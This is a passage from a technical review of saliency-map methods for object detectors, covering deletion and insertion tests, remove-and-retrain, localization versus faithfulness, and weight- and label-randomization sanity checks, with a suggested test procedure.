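SGBP has the best total. It is clearly ahead on maps that explain the class, but ties with GBP on maps that explain the box and comes second to SIG on insertion.

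The last row leaves out EfficientDet-D0, where GBP is the plain gradient. On the other two detectors, GBP overtakes SIG for second place.

SIG beat IG in all 24 comparisons, and IG came last in 20 of them. Smoothing helped GBP less reliably, since SGBP beat GBP in only 16. The comparisons aren't independent, because several measures use the same detections and often the same maps. Even so, SIG beat IG on every detector, in both tests and both settings.

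One possible reason is the shape of the maps. Deleting scattered pixels leaves neighbouring pixels that still show the dog's fur, while deleting a connected patch removes the fur altogether. If smoothing mainly connects the scattered pixels, SIG may score better because deleting the pixels it highlights destroys more of the picture, even if it locates the important parts no better. Blurring the IG map slightly and repeating the test would help check this. If the blurred map scored as well as SIG, the gain would come from connecting the pixels, and the thousands of extra gradient computations would be unnecessary.

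### What the ranks leave out

Ranks don't show how far apart the scores are. Areas of 0.200, 0.201, 0.202 and 0.300 get the same ranks, 1 to 4, as areas of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. Padmanabhan and colleagues also plot all the scores together and comment that the methods "perform similarly when considering all object detectors". SGBP may therefore rank first by only a very small margin.

The ranking also doesn't include a random pixel order or an edge filter for comparison, so it doesn't show that the maps from IG, which came last, are worse than chance, or that those from SGBP, which came first, are much better.

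Adding the ranks gives every measure equal weight, but a user who cares only about why the detector called something a dog needs only the class columns. For someone studying badly placed boxes, GBP did as well as SGBP with a small fraction of the computation.

The researchers describe these results as consistent with their user study, in which people also preferred SGBP overall. However, SSD512 is the only detector for which the same method was best in both evaluations.

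With GBP on EfficientDet-D0, deleting pixels in the order given by a merged map, which combines the maps for several of the detection's outputs, lowered the class probability faster than using the class map alone. With SGBP, the class map alone did better. On this detector, GBP computes the plain gradient of the class logit, which was therefore a poor guide to the pixels that support the class.

### Does SSD512 have the most faithful maps?

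In their abstract, Padmanabhan and colleagues write that SSD is explained more faithfully than the other detectors, whichever method one uses. In the introduction and conclusion of the same paper, they say that no detector is clearly better explained. The ranking of detectors in their appendix shows where both statements come from. For each method, it ranks the three detectors on the same eight measures, and the sums are as follows:

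| Method | SSD512 | EfficientDet-D0 | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| GBP | 14 | 19 | 15 |
| SGBP | 13 | 16 | 19 |
| IG | 14 | 15 | 19 |
| SIG | 13 | 16 | 19 |

SSD512 has the lowest sum with all four methods, but it leads by only one point for GBP and IG. It also comes last on the DBS and DCR measures with every method.

A more basic problem with comparing detectors this way is that the area under the curve also depends on how confident the detector is. Suppose a second detector reacts to every deletion in the same proportion as the first, but with half the confidence: 0.45, 0.2, 0.1, 0.05 and 0. Its area is 0.144 instead of 0.2875, so its map looks twice as good although it ranks the pixels equally well. In the insertion test, the same halving makes the map look worse. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) points out that curves from classifiers with differently calibrated outputs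 can't be compared directly, and proposes normalising the areas first.

The scores also depend on how easily a detector's box moves. If a box moves as soon as any pixels change, its IoU falls early in the deletion test and recovers late in the insertion test. Faster R-CNN shows this pattern in the single-box setting, where it ranks first for IoU under deletion and last under insertion with every method. SSD512 ranks last under deletion and first under insertion, as one would expect if its box barely moves. Padmanabhan and colleagues observe that region proposals are more sensitive than fixed anchor boxes. These ranks probably depend more on the stability of the detectors' boxes than on the faithfulness of the maps.

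The ranking of the detectors also barely depends on the method. On four of the eight measures (ICS, DBS, IBS and ICR), the ranking is the same for GBP, SGBP, IG and SIG, although their maps look quite different. If the scores mainly reflected map quality, changing the method should change the ranking more often.

Some evidence favours SSD512, which ranks first in both tests for class probability on the original box with three of the four methods. Lower confidence or general fragility alone would not produce this result, since each helps in one test and hurts in the other. But the two tests degrade the image differently. Padmanabhan and colleagues start insertion from a blurred image, so a detector that is robust to blur but sensitive to deleted pixels could rank first in both tests regardless of the map.

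The objects being explained also differ between detectors, because each detector is tested on its own detections. SSD512 was the least accurate of the three, with a mean average precision of 46.5%, against 53.0% for EfficientDet-D0 and 54.4% for Faster R-CNN on somewhat different test images. If SSD512 finds mostly large, clear objects, its detections are easier to explain.

The researchers suggest that SSD's simpler architecture may explain the result, and they call for more experiments. A suitable experiment would use only objects that all three detectors find, divide each curve by its starting probability, and compare every map with a random pixel order on the same detector. For example, a map that scores 0.29 on a detector where a random order scores 0.49 is far better than chance, while a map that scores 0.12 on a detector where a random order scores 0.15 is only slightly better than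 chance, despite its lower score.

### Unnatural images and fill colours

The main objection to the deletion and insertion tests is that a photograph with half its pixels painted grey resembles nothing in the training data. The probability the detector assigns to the dog may fall because the picture is damaged, whether or not the removed pixels mattered.

The tests remove the same number of pixels for every map, but this only partly equalises the damage. A solid grey patch and thousands of grey dots can cover the same area but may disturb a convolution very differently. Removing pixels in a random order helps to measure the overall effect of damage, though the pattern it leaves is closer to that of scattered maps than to that of smooth ones.

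The choice of fill colour raises a separate difficulty. Painting a grey pixel grey removes nothing, however important the pixel is. For IG, the fill also interacts with the baseline image. Take a score that is a weighted sum of the pixels, a black baseline at 0 and a grey fill at 0.5:

| | Value | Weight | IG attribution | Drop in score with grey fill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First pixel | 1.0 | 2 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
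| Second pixel | 0.6 | 4 | 2.4 | 0.4 |

IG ranks the second pixel higher, so it does worse on the test. With a black fill, the drops would be 2.0 and 2.4, the same as the IG attributions. Padmanabhan and colleagues don't report their baseline, so a mismatch between baseline and fill may have contributed to IG's poor results. Repeating the test with the fill equal to the baseline would show how much it contributed. IG would have an advantage in that version, so a fair comparison needs other fills as well.

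### How reliable are the scores?

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, tested such scores on a small image classifier, using the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, which are 32 by 32 pixels. They compared four explanation methods and an edge filter, filling deleted pixels with either the dataset's average colour or random colours. When they deleted the most important pixels first, the gradient times the input did best with the average colour, but SHAP, another attribution method, did best with random colours.

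Tomsett and colleagues then deleted the least important pixels first. The probability should stay high if the map is good. This nearly reversed the ranking, and the edge filter, which doesn't use the classifier at all, was among the best. They suggest that edge-like maps give low importance to large areas of flat colour, and that painting those areas with an average colour removes little information. Painting the pixels along an edge only changes the contrast, so the edge remains.

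They also measured how consistently the scores ranked the methods across images. Their statistic, Krippendorff's alpha, is 1 if the ranking is the same for every image and 0 if the agreement is no better than chance. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value was 0.48, and leaving out the edge filter reduced it to 0.37. So even a precise average over thousands of images can be a poor guide to which method will work best on a new image.

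Tomsett and colleagues tested only one classifier, and the only method they share with the detector comparison is the plain gradient, which they call sensitivity analysis. They present their results as an illustration that these scores can be unreliable, and advise others to run the same checks on their own models. Padmanabhan and colleagues cite the study as a source of more advanced metrics, but it only offers ways to check metrics. Padmanabhan and colleagues report averaged curves, which don't show how well the results agree from image to image. If they kept the curve for each detection, they could compute alpha without running the detector again.

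Later work supports this caution. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey, finds that different faithfulness tests usually disagree about which method is best. It also describes Fake-CAM, a deliberately absurd map that beat leading methods on existing metrics. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends using several different metrics and reporting where they disagree. For detectors, running both deletion and insertion, each with two ways of filling in the missing pixels, would be a modest start.

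### Retraining after removing the pixels

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, answer the objection about unnatural images by training a new network on the damaged ones. They call their test ROAR, for "remove and retrain":

1. Compute a map for every training and test image.
2. Replace the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the pixels with the average colour.
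3. Train a new classifier from scratch on the altered images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images.

If the map found the useful pixels, the new classifier should be much less accurate. Its training images also contained grey pixels, so they are no longer an unfamiliar kind of input.

With 90% of the pixels removed at random, the original ImageNet classifier had an accuracy of 0.5%, while one retrained on such images reached 63.53%. Accuracy on undamaged photographs was 76.68%. The remaining 10% of the pixels therefore contained enough information to classify most images, and the original classifier's accuracy fell so far mostly because it had not been trained on damaged images.

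Removing features without retraining the model can make a bad ranking look good. Hooker and colleagues showed this with artificial data that had 16 features, only four of them informative. They removed the uninformative features first, which is the worst possible ranking. Without retraining, accuracy still fell fairly quickly, as it would under a good ranking. With retraining, it stayed level until 75% of the features were gone and the informative ones began to be removed.

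They tested the plain gradient, GBP and IG on three photograph collections, each alone and with several kinds of smoothing. IG used a black baseline and 25 steps, and smoothing used 15 noisy copies. They trained five classifiers for each setting. GBP, IG and the plain gradient did no better than a random order. Ordinary SmoothGrad, the kind of averaging in SGBP and SIG, did worse than a single map.

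*Efficient Saliency Maps for Explainable AI* (2019) reprints some of the ImageNet accuracies, in per cent. Lower is better in this test.

| Pixels removed | Random order | Plain gradient | GBP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 72.65 | 72.94 | 72.29 |
| 30% | 71.02 | 72.22 | 71.91 |
| 50% | 69.13 | 70.97 | 71.18 |
| 70% | 67.06 | 70.72 | 71.48 |
| 90% | 63.53 | 66.75 | 70.38 |

Both the pixels GBP ranks highest and those it ranks lowest were more useful to a new classifier than a random selection. After removal of GBP's top 90%, the new classifier was almost seven points more accurate than after random removal. This doesn't show that GBP's top pixels are useless, because the same source also reports the opposite test, which keeps only the top 10%. In that test, GBP's pixels gave an accuracy of 71.03%, against 63.53% for random ones.

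This makes sense if the shape of the removed area also carries information. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) objects that a retrained network can use the positions of the missing pixels. If the pixels that GBP scores highest trace a dog's outline, removing them leaves a gap with the same shape. A map can therefore score badly in ROAR because it traces the object well.

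ROAR also evaluates a retrained network instead of the one that produced the maps, and the retrained network may use cues that the original ignored. If ears and tail both identify a dog, removing the ears may not lower the accuracy, even if the original network relied on them. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge both limitations. They use several removal levels so that a sudden drop in accuracy can reveal such redundancy.

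Even with these reservations, ROAR weakens the case for smoothing. The detector study found that SIG always beat IG, while Hooker and colleagues found no benefit from ordinary averaging. These results can both be correct, since the detector study involved no retraining and Hooker and colleagues retrained classifiers. But the detector result may be partly due to how smooth maps damage an image. In another ROAR experiment, on CIFAR-10, *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) found that IG did poorly despite satisfying its axioms. Removing the pixels it ranked highest left the object's main features visible, which fits the explanation that the dots in its maps are too scattered.

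Two other ways of combining noisy maps did far better than random in ROAR. SmoothGrad-Squared squares each map before averaging, and VarGrad takes the variance across the maps. For the earlier pixel whose gradient is 5 on half the copies and −5 on the rest, the average square is 25, although the ordinary average is 0. SmoothGrad-Squared thus ranks pixels with large gradients of either sign highly. VarGrad ranks pixels by how much their gradients vary between copies, so a pixel with a steady gradient of 5 has a variance of 0 and ranks lowest. According to Hooker and colleagues, the public SmoothGrad code squares by default, so users should check which version they have. Neither variant appears in the detector comparison, although both could reuse the noisy maps that SGBP and SIG require.

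Running ROAR on detectors would take a lot of computation, since testing four methods on three detectors at five removal levels with five repeats requires 300 training runs. The researcher would also have to decide how to combine the maps of a dozen objects into one order of pixel removal for each photograph.

### The four methods among other detector methods

Petsiuk and colleagues compared their masking method, D-RISE, with the plain gradient and Grad-CAM on YOLOv3, a one-stage detector, using all its detections in the COCO validation images. The pointing game in the table measures how often a map's brightest point falls inside the object's annotated box.

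| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Pointing game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.0464 | 0.4561 | 73.0% |
| Grad-CAM | 0.0762 | 0.4050 | 52.3% |
| D-RISE | 0.0440 | 0.5622 | 96.6% |

The plain gradient scored nearly as well as D-RISE on deletion but much worse on insertion. The comparison favored D-RISE because the tests measured the same combined similarity score that D-RISE uses to build its maps, while the other two methods explained only a class probability. D-RISE took about 70 seconds per image on YOLOv3 and 170 on Faster R-CNN, with 5,000 masks. The table includes none of the four methods, but its first row is the closest available reference for what Padmanabhan and colleagues call GBP on EfficientDet-D0.

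More recent comparisons also omit these four methods. In *ODExAI*, Nguyen, Nguyen and Cao (2025) tested D-RISE, another masking method called D-CLOSE, and G-CAME, a detector version of Grad-CAM, using YOLOX and Faster R-CNN on two photo datasets. D-CLOSE had the best score, measured as insertion area minus deletion area, in all four combinations of detector and dataset, although the paper's text gives the number as three. On Faster R-CNN with COCO images, D-CLOSE scored 0.863, D-RISE 0.715 and G-CAME 0.549. G-CAME took 0.54 seconds per map, compared with 71 for D-CLOSE and 99 for D-RISE.

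Xiang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *PIEDet*, built a detector that produces its own class maps and compared these with maps from Grad-CAM, two Grad-CAM variants, D-RISE, and ODAM, which uses gradients to explain individual detections. Like Padmanabhan and colleagues, they tracked class probability and IoU separately. On low-light photographs, ODAM had the best deletion and insertion scores for both outputs, even though the test used one shared map for all objects of a class to suit PIEDet. A gradient method can therefore compete with masking on faithfulness, but ODAM weights feature maps, so this result can't be extended to GBP or IG.

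D-RISE appears in all three comparisons, and its scores show why areas from different studies don't belong in one ranking:

| Detector and images | D-RISE deletion | D-RISE insertion |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3, COCO | 0.044 | 0.562 |
| YOLOX, COCO | 0.043 | 0.812 |
| Faster R-CNN, COCO | 0.152 | 0.867 |
| Faster R-CNN, PASCAL VOC | 0.206 | 0.783 |
| Low-light photographs in the PIEDet study | 0.394 | 0.070 |

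The same method's deletion area varies ninefold depending on the detector, the images and the details of the test. Among these sources, only the 2022 comparison covers GBP, SGBP, IG and SIG on detectors. The study of weighted baselines on RetinaNet and RT-DETR adds deletion scores for two versions of IG with several baselines, but not for GBP, SGBP or SIG. Nobody has yet compared SGBP or SIG with D-RISE, D-CLOSE or ODAM on the same detections.

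### Better localization is not better faithfulness

Many comparisons also report localization, which measures how well a map agrees with the annotated object. Examples include the pointing game and the share of the map's total brightness that falls inside the object's box. Neither score requires running the detector on an altered image.

The method with the best localization is not always the most faithful. In the comparison by Nguyen and colleagues, G-CAME had the best localization in every combination and the worst faithfulness. On Faster R-CNN with COCO images, its brightest point fell on the object 96% of the time, against 88% for D-CLOSE. G-CAME's design partly explains these results, because it multiplies the map by a bell-shaped mask that suppresses everything away from the object. If the detector used the dog to find the frisbee, the mask would suppress the dog in the map.

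Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, studied the difference on brain scans. They trained a tumour classifier in the usual way and again with an extra objective, which rewards Grad-CAM maps that move with the image when it is flipped or cropped. The results are averages over five splits of the patients:

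| Score | Usual training | Extra objective |
|---|---|---|
| Brightest point inside the tumour | 27.2% | 36.0% |
| Share of brightness inside the tumour | 11.2% | 18.0% |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Removal of whole regions (higher is better) | 0.57 | 0.57 |

Localization clearly improved. Of the three faithfulness scores, one improved, one got worse and one stayed the same. The changes in insertion and deletion are smaller than the variation between splits, so they are weak evidence that faithfulness changed. The experiment also compares two networks, so the problem of different confidence levels applies here too.

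For pituitary tumours, both classifiers were more than 94% accurate, yet the map's brightest point fell inside the tumour less than 13% of the time. The maps could be bad, or they could be correctly showing that the classifiers used other parts of the scan, since earlier research had found that the tumour type in this dataset can be predicted from those parts. Akter and colleagues therefore recommend reporting localization and faithfulness separately.

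An experiment in which the cause of a detector's output is known can separate the two. Petsiuk and colleagues drew a coloured dot on one upper corner of the box around every fire hydrant and stop sign in COCO, and trained YOLOv3 on the altered images. Moving the dot to an empty part of a picture could make the detector find a hydrant there, and D-RISE correctly highlighted the dot. When they moved the dot inside a real hydrant's box, the predicted box became narrower. The same test could also be used on the four gradient methods. A faithful class map should highlight the dot even when it lies outside the hydrant, which the pointing game would count as a miss, and the map for the box edge that moved should highlight it too.

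## Testing whether the maps depend on what the detector learned

A map can score well in a deletion test partly because it follows shapes in the photograph. Randomization tests check for this by keeping the photograph the same and changing the network. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two such tests for image classifiers.

The weight test replaces the trained weights with random numbers, starting at the output layer and working back towards the image. After each step, the researcher recomputes the map and compares it with the original. Adebayo and colleagues also randomized single layers while leaving the others intact.

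The label test compares a network's maps with those of a second network trained on the same images with shuffled labels. Adebayo and colleagues trained the second network until it was more than 95% accurate on its training images. It had memorized the shuffled labels, so it did no better than guessing on new images.

### What happened on classifiers

Adebayo and colleagues used Inception v3 on photographs for the weight test, and small networks on pictures of digits and clothes for both tests.

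| Method | After randomizing the weights | After shuffling the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Map changes | Map changes |
| SmoothGrad | Map changes | Map changes |
| GBP | Map hardly changes | Map changes, but most of the digit still looks important |
| IG | Signs change, outline stays | Signs change, outline stays |

In one example, a network trained to estimate bone age and a completely random one produced GBP maps of a hand X-ray that were almost impossible to tell apart. This agrees with the proof by Nie and colleagues that GBP roughly copies the image when the weights are random.

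According to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), SmoothGrad's map changes a great deal but becomes a noisy edge map rather than pure noise. Adebayo and colleagues explain how edges can appear without training. In a network with one 3 by 3 filter, a pixel's gradient depends on which of the nine surrounding ReLUs are active. In a flat area they are usually all active or all inactive, so the gradient is uniform, while an edge produces a different pattern.

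IG's result depends on whether the comparison keeps the signs. Take a linear score on four pixels with a black baseline:

| Pixel value | Trained weight | Trained attribution | Random weight | Random attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.2 | −1 | −0.1 |
| 0.5 | −1 | −0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1.0 | 1 | 1.0 | 1 | 1.0 |

When signs are ignored, both maps rank the pixels in the same order, so their rank correlation is 1, but it drops to 0.2 when signs are kept. The brightness of the photograph determines much of the order, regardless of the weights. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, also found that multiplying by the input carries the picture's structure into the map.

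On Inception v3, IG's signed rank correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, while the rank correlation of absolute values stayed high. IG therefore passes the weight test if the maps keep their signs, but does poorly if they show only absolute values. Sundararajan and Taly's reply, *A Note about* (2018), also prints the sum of the attributions under each map as the layers are randomized, so readers can see any collapse in the total even when the maps are rescaled.

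### Twelve pairs of detector and method

In their 2023 study, Padmanabhan and colleagues ran the weight test on GBP, SGBP, IG and SIG with each of their three detectors, using 15 images from COCO. They randomized the weights from the last layers backwards and show maps at 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%. For the class maps, they measured the change by structural similarity (SSIM), which compares two maps within small windows. It multiplies a factor for brightness by a factor for pattern:

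$$\mathrm{SSIM} = \frac{2 m_1 m_2 + c}{m_1^2 + m_2^2 + c} \times \frac{2 v_{12} + d}{v_1 + v_2 + d}$$

Here $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the means of the two maps in the window, $v_1$ and $v_2$ their variances and $v_{12}$ their covariance. The small constants $c$ and $d$ prevent division by zero. The score is 1 for identical windows and about 0 for unrelated ones.

The researchers also judged the maps from the fully randomized detectors by eye, on six criteria. The last column below shows how a plain edge filter, which does not use the detector, would rate under their rules on a photograph with several objects.

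| Question about the map after randomization | Yes | No | Edge filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it look like an edge filter's output? | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Does it highlight only the detected object? | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| Does it highlight more than one object? | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| Has its texture changed? | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Does it show artefacts, such as a checkerboard? | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| Has its range of values changed? | +1 | −1 | −1 |

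A method that earns at least one +1 gets an extra point, which the paper treats as passing the test. The highest score is therefore 7. One unfavourable answer reduces it to 5, and three reduce it to 1. Padmanabhan and colleagues report these scores:

| Method | EfficientDet-D0 | SSD512 | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| GBP | 7 | 5 | 1 |
| SGBP | 7 | 5 | 1 |
| IG | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| SIG | 7 | 5 | 5 |

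The edge filter's six answers add up to 0, and the extra point brings it to 1, so it would "pass" with the same score as GBP and SGBP on Faster R-CNN. The pass mark is too easy to reach because a change in the range of values is enough, and random weights nearly always change the size of the gradients. The questions about one object and several objects also overlap, so one observation can count twice. Each answer records what most of the 15 detections showed, so a method can fail on seven of them and still get full marks.

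On Faster R-CNN, the GBP and SGBP maps keep their checkerboard when the weights are random, and this raises their SSIM. Suppose a window of the trained map alternates between 0.2 and 0.6, and the same window of the random map between 0.1 and 0.5. Both variances are 0.04. If the bright squares coincide, the covariance is also 0.04 and the SSIM is about 0.96, even if one map is brightest on the dog and the other on the lawn. The layers fix the position of the checkerboard, so it can stay aligned when the weights change. Averaging each map over blocks as large as the repeating pattern before comparing them would separate changes in where the maps are brightest from the shared checkerboard.

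### Conclusions that don't match the experiments

The paper gives conflicting verdicts on the weight test, and reports the label test for only one detector.

| Detector | Weight test, results text | Weight test, elsewhere in the paper | Label test |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientDet-D0 | All methods pass | Passes | Not reported |
| SSD512 | All methods pass | Conclusion calls its maps insensitive to the weights | Not reported |
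| Faster R-CNN | All methods pass | Captions of the SGBP figures say it fails | Not reported |
| SSD with VGG16, trained on sonar images | Not reported | Not reported | All methods pass |

The paper's conclusion states that only EfficientDet-D0 passes both tests. But the paper reports a label test for only one detector, the SSD model trained to find marine debris, and that model passed.

For that test, Padmanabhan and colleagues trained a second model with random class labels and noisy box coordinates until it reached 80% mean average precision on its training data. The maps changed for every method, but the amount of change varied by class. With SIG, the map of a chain changed substantially and that of a drink carton became patchy, while another object's map changed only in texture and strength. The researchers therefore suggest running the test separately for each class.

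In the three published SIG examples, the peak values of the two maps differ by a factor of more than ten trillion. The weaker map explains a score that hardly changes with the pixels, so a saturated output may cause part of this difference. The study also has no second detector trained on correct labels from different starting weights. Such a detector's maps would differ somewhat from the first detector's, and the effect of random labels should be larger than that difference.

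The perfect scores on EfficientDet-D0 also fail to show that GBP's maps depend on what the detector learned, because GBP is the same as the plain gradient on that model, and the plain gradient had already passed on classifiers. In the table, GBP differs from the plain gradient only on SSD512, where it scored 5, and Faster R-CNN, where it scored 1.

This also weakens the paper's main claim that explainability depends more on the detector than on the method. Without the mislabelled EfficientDet-D0 results, GBP's score differs by 4 points between detectors, the same as the difference between GBP and IG on Faster R-CNN. These scores come from one set of visual judgements on 15 detections, so they are not good evidence that either the detector or the method matters more.

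### Does the choice of task decide the result?

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that a method can fail the weight test because the task is too simple. In a picture of a handwritten digit, the digit is the only thing to highlight. A map of a random network that responds to pen strokes will highlight it, and so will a good map of the trained network. The two maps agree, but not because of a flaw in the explanation method.

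They built tasks in which the correct map differs from the one a random network would produce. In one, each image contained a digit and sometimes an added shape. One network learned to name the digit and another to identify the added shape. Another task put two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. GBP passed, as did the plain gradient. The GBP maps highlighted the object relevant to the trained network's task, while the random network's maps covered both objects.

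These results show that GBP maps can change with training. They don't disprove the failures on ordinary photographs, and the evidence is a set of example pictures with no similarity score. The paired-photograph network was right only about 77% of the time. Still, the objection is a good reason to run the test on the detector and images one uses.

COCO photographs often contain several objects, which makes them more like the paired photographs than the digits. But a detector adds another problem, because an SSD logit depends only on a limited part of the image around its anchor box, whatever the weights are. Two maps for the same anchor can therefore be similar just because both are blank outside that area. Comparing the maps only inside that area avoids this problem.

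### Noisy maps and half-random networks

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, noticed that the weight test and occlusion tests rank the methods differently. In an occlusion test on classifiers, which replaces image patches with blurred ones, GBP clearly beat the plain gradient and IG, but it did worse than both in the weight test. GBP also outranked IG in most of the deletion and insertion tests on detectors.

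One reason a method can look more sensitive to the weights is noise, which lowers the SSIM between its maps. Suppose two smooth maps each have a variance of 1 and their covariance is 0.5. If their means are equal and the constants are negligible, their SSIM is 0.5. Adding independent noise with a variance of 9 to each map raises each variance to 10 but leaves the covariance unchanged, so the SSIM falls to 0.05 even though the underlying signals differ no more than before. This fits the calibration by Adebayo and colleagues, in which comparisons between gradient maps and random noise gave values close to zero. Noise probably also makes the gradient maps of EfficientDet-D0 look more sensitive to the weights.

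The order of randomization also keeps the maps similar, because the later layers are randomized first. If the early layers don't respond to a patch of grass, the later layers can't either, whether trained or random, so a faithful map should leave it dark before and after randomization. Strong features also tend to stay influential. If one group of features is five times as active as another of equal size, then by Binder and colleagues' theorem, the chance that the weaker group contributes more under random weights is at most about 6%. Skip connections, which carry signals past a layer unchanged, preserve even more of the original network.

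*Explainable Multi-Camera 3D Object Detection with Transformer-Based Saliency Maps* (2023) reports that the maps for a transformer detector for driving were meaningless when all its weights were random. With a trained backbone and a random decoder, the maps were noisy but still highlighted some relevant objects. The backbone had learned something about those objects, so the remaining highlights aren't evidence of a bad method.

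This objection applies to the SSIM values at 25%, 50% and 75% in the 2023 detector study, but not to its six visual criteria, which use fully random detectors. Binder and colleagues accept that a map should change when the weights do, but they recommend using the test only to decide whether there is an effect, not to rank methods that pass.

### Repairs and newer tests

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried two repairs. The first randomizes the layers from the image side upwards and averages each map over 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing. This raised the SSIM of the plain gradient and SmoothGrad but hardly affected that of GBP. The largest gap between methods shrank only from 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18, so noise explains at most part of GBP's disadvantage.

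The other repair avoids comparing pixels. It measures how evenly a map's values spread over the bins of a histogram, using the entropy $\xi$, and calculates the relative rise when all the weights become random:

$$q = \frac{\xi(\text{random}) - \xi(\text{trained})}{\xi(\text{trained})}$$

On this measure, GBP ranked above the plain gradient and SmoothGrad. This is weak support for GBP, because a histogram ignores where the values are. If a GBP map shows only a few outlines with trained weights but the whole photograph with random weights, the entropy can rise for the same reason that GBP failed before. Hedström and colleagues found that every method's maps changed somewhat with the weights, so every method passed when the test was treated as yes-or-no, but none was consistently best.

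How much the maps appear to change depends on how similarity is measured. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) randomized a medical image classifier that produces its own maps. The new maps still had a cosine similarity of 0.963 to the originals, but only 10.9% of the top tenth of patches matched, against 10% by chance. A smooth map without negative values can keep a high cosine similarity even when it highlights different patches. IG maps changed the most by cosine similarity, which fell to 0.628.

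In *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception* (2026), the maps of a steering network still had a rank correlation of 0.56 with the originals after full randomization of the weights. The maps of YOLOP, another driving network, became almost constant, which left the correlation undefined. An almost constant map differs from the original, but that doesn't show that the method responds sensibly to the weights.

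*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) compares the backward calculations as well as the maps. On several classifiers, randomizing the weights changed the routes through the network almost completely, yet some maps kept their structure. For one method on a transformer, the rank correlation was still 0.454. The paper concludes that the map had failed even though the calculation behind it had changed. A user sees only the map, so the change in the calculation doesn't make up for that failure. None of these newer studies repeats the test for the four methods on an object detector.

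### A test to run on your own detector

The weight test needs no training, and anyone who can compute the maps can run it:

1. Pick about 50 detections of different classes and sizes. Choose a target score for each, such as the class logit, and record its anchor box.
2. Compute the signed maps and save them before any rescaling. For SGBP and SIG, also save the random noise so that the next steps can reuse it.
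3. Randomize every weight in the detector, including the batch normalisation values, with the initialization normally used for training. Repeat this with five random seeds.
4. Compute each map again from the same anchor box. A random detector may return no useful final boxes, so matching them won't work. For Faster R-CNN, reuse the proposals from the trained detector.
5. Average the maps over small blocks to remove any checkerboard. Within the area that can affect the score, measure the rank correlation with and without signs, and the overlap between the top 10% of blocks.
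6. As a control, compare each trained map with random-detector maps of other photographs, using the same anchor. For Faster R-CNN, use the same proposal coordinates.

The control measures how much similarity comes from the architecture alone. If the unsigned correlation is 0.55 for the same photograph and 0.50 for others, the photograph adds little. If the values are 0.85 and 0.10, the map mostly reproduces the photograph. There is no accepted cut-off, so the user should set one before looking at the results. One reasonable rule is that a method fails if the gap between the two correlations exceeds 0.3 for more than half the detections.

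| Result with a fully random detector | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Correlations and overlap are close to the control | Pass |
| The map still traces the same object, and the unsigned correlation is far above the control | Fail for maps of absolute values |
| The signed correlation is close to the control, but the unsigned one is far above it | Pass only if the map is shown with signs |
| The map is blank or almost constant | No verdict: check the target score and try another initialization |
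| Similarity is high even between different photographs | No verdict: the architecture dominates the comparison |

With 50 detections and five seeds, the random detectors require 250 maps per target score. At 10 milliseconds per backward pass, GBP takes 2.5 seconds and SIG, with 20 noisy copies and 50 steps, takes about 42 minutes.

A method that fails the test with fully random weights needs no further testing for that detector. If it passes, randomizing only the class-prediction layers shows whether its class maps depend on those layers. The maps before and after this step normally share some similarity because the backbone is still trained, so this step can't fail a method by itself. However, a map that doesn't change at all is still suspicious if the class scores have changed completely.

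The label test is worth adding if the detector is small enough to retrain. The user should shuffle the class labels object by object, since renaming every dog "cat" would leave the task unchanged. The boxes can stay correct if the test covers only class maps. A third detector, trained on the correct labels from a different random start, provides the comparison. The explanation method fails if the shuffled-label detector's class maps resemble the originals as closely as the third detector's do.
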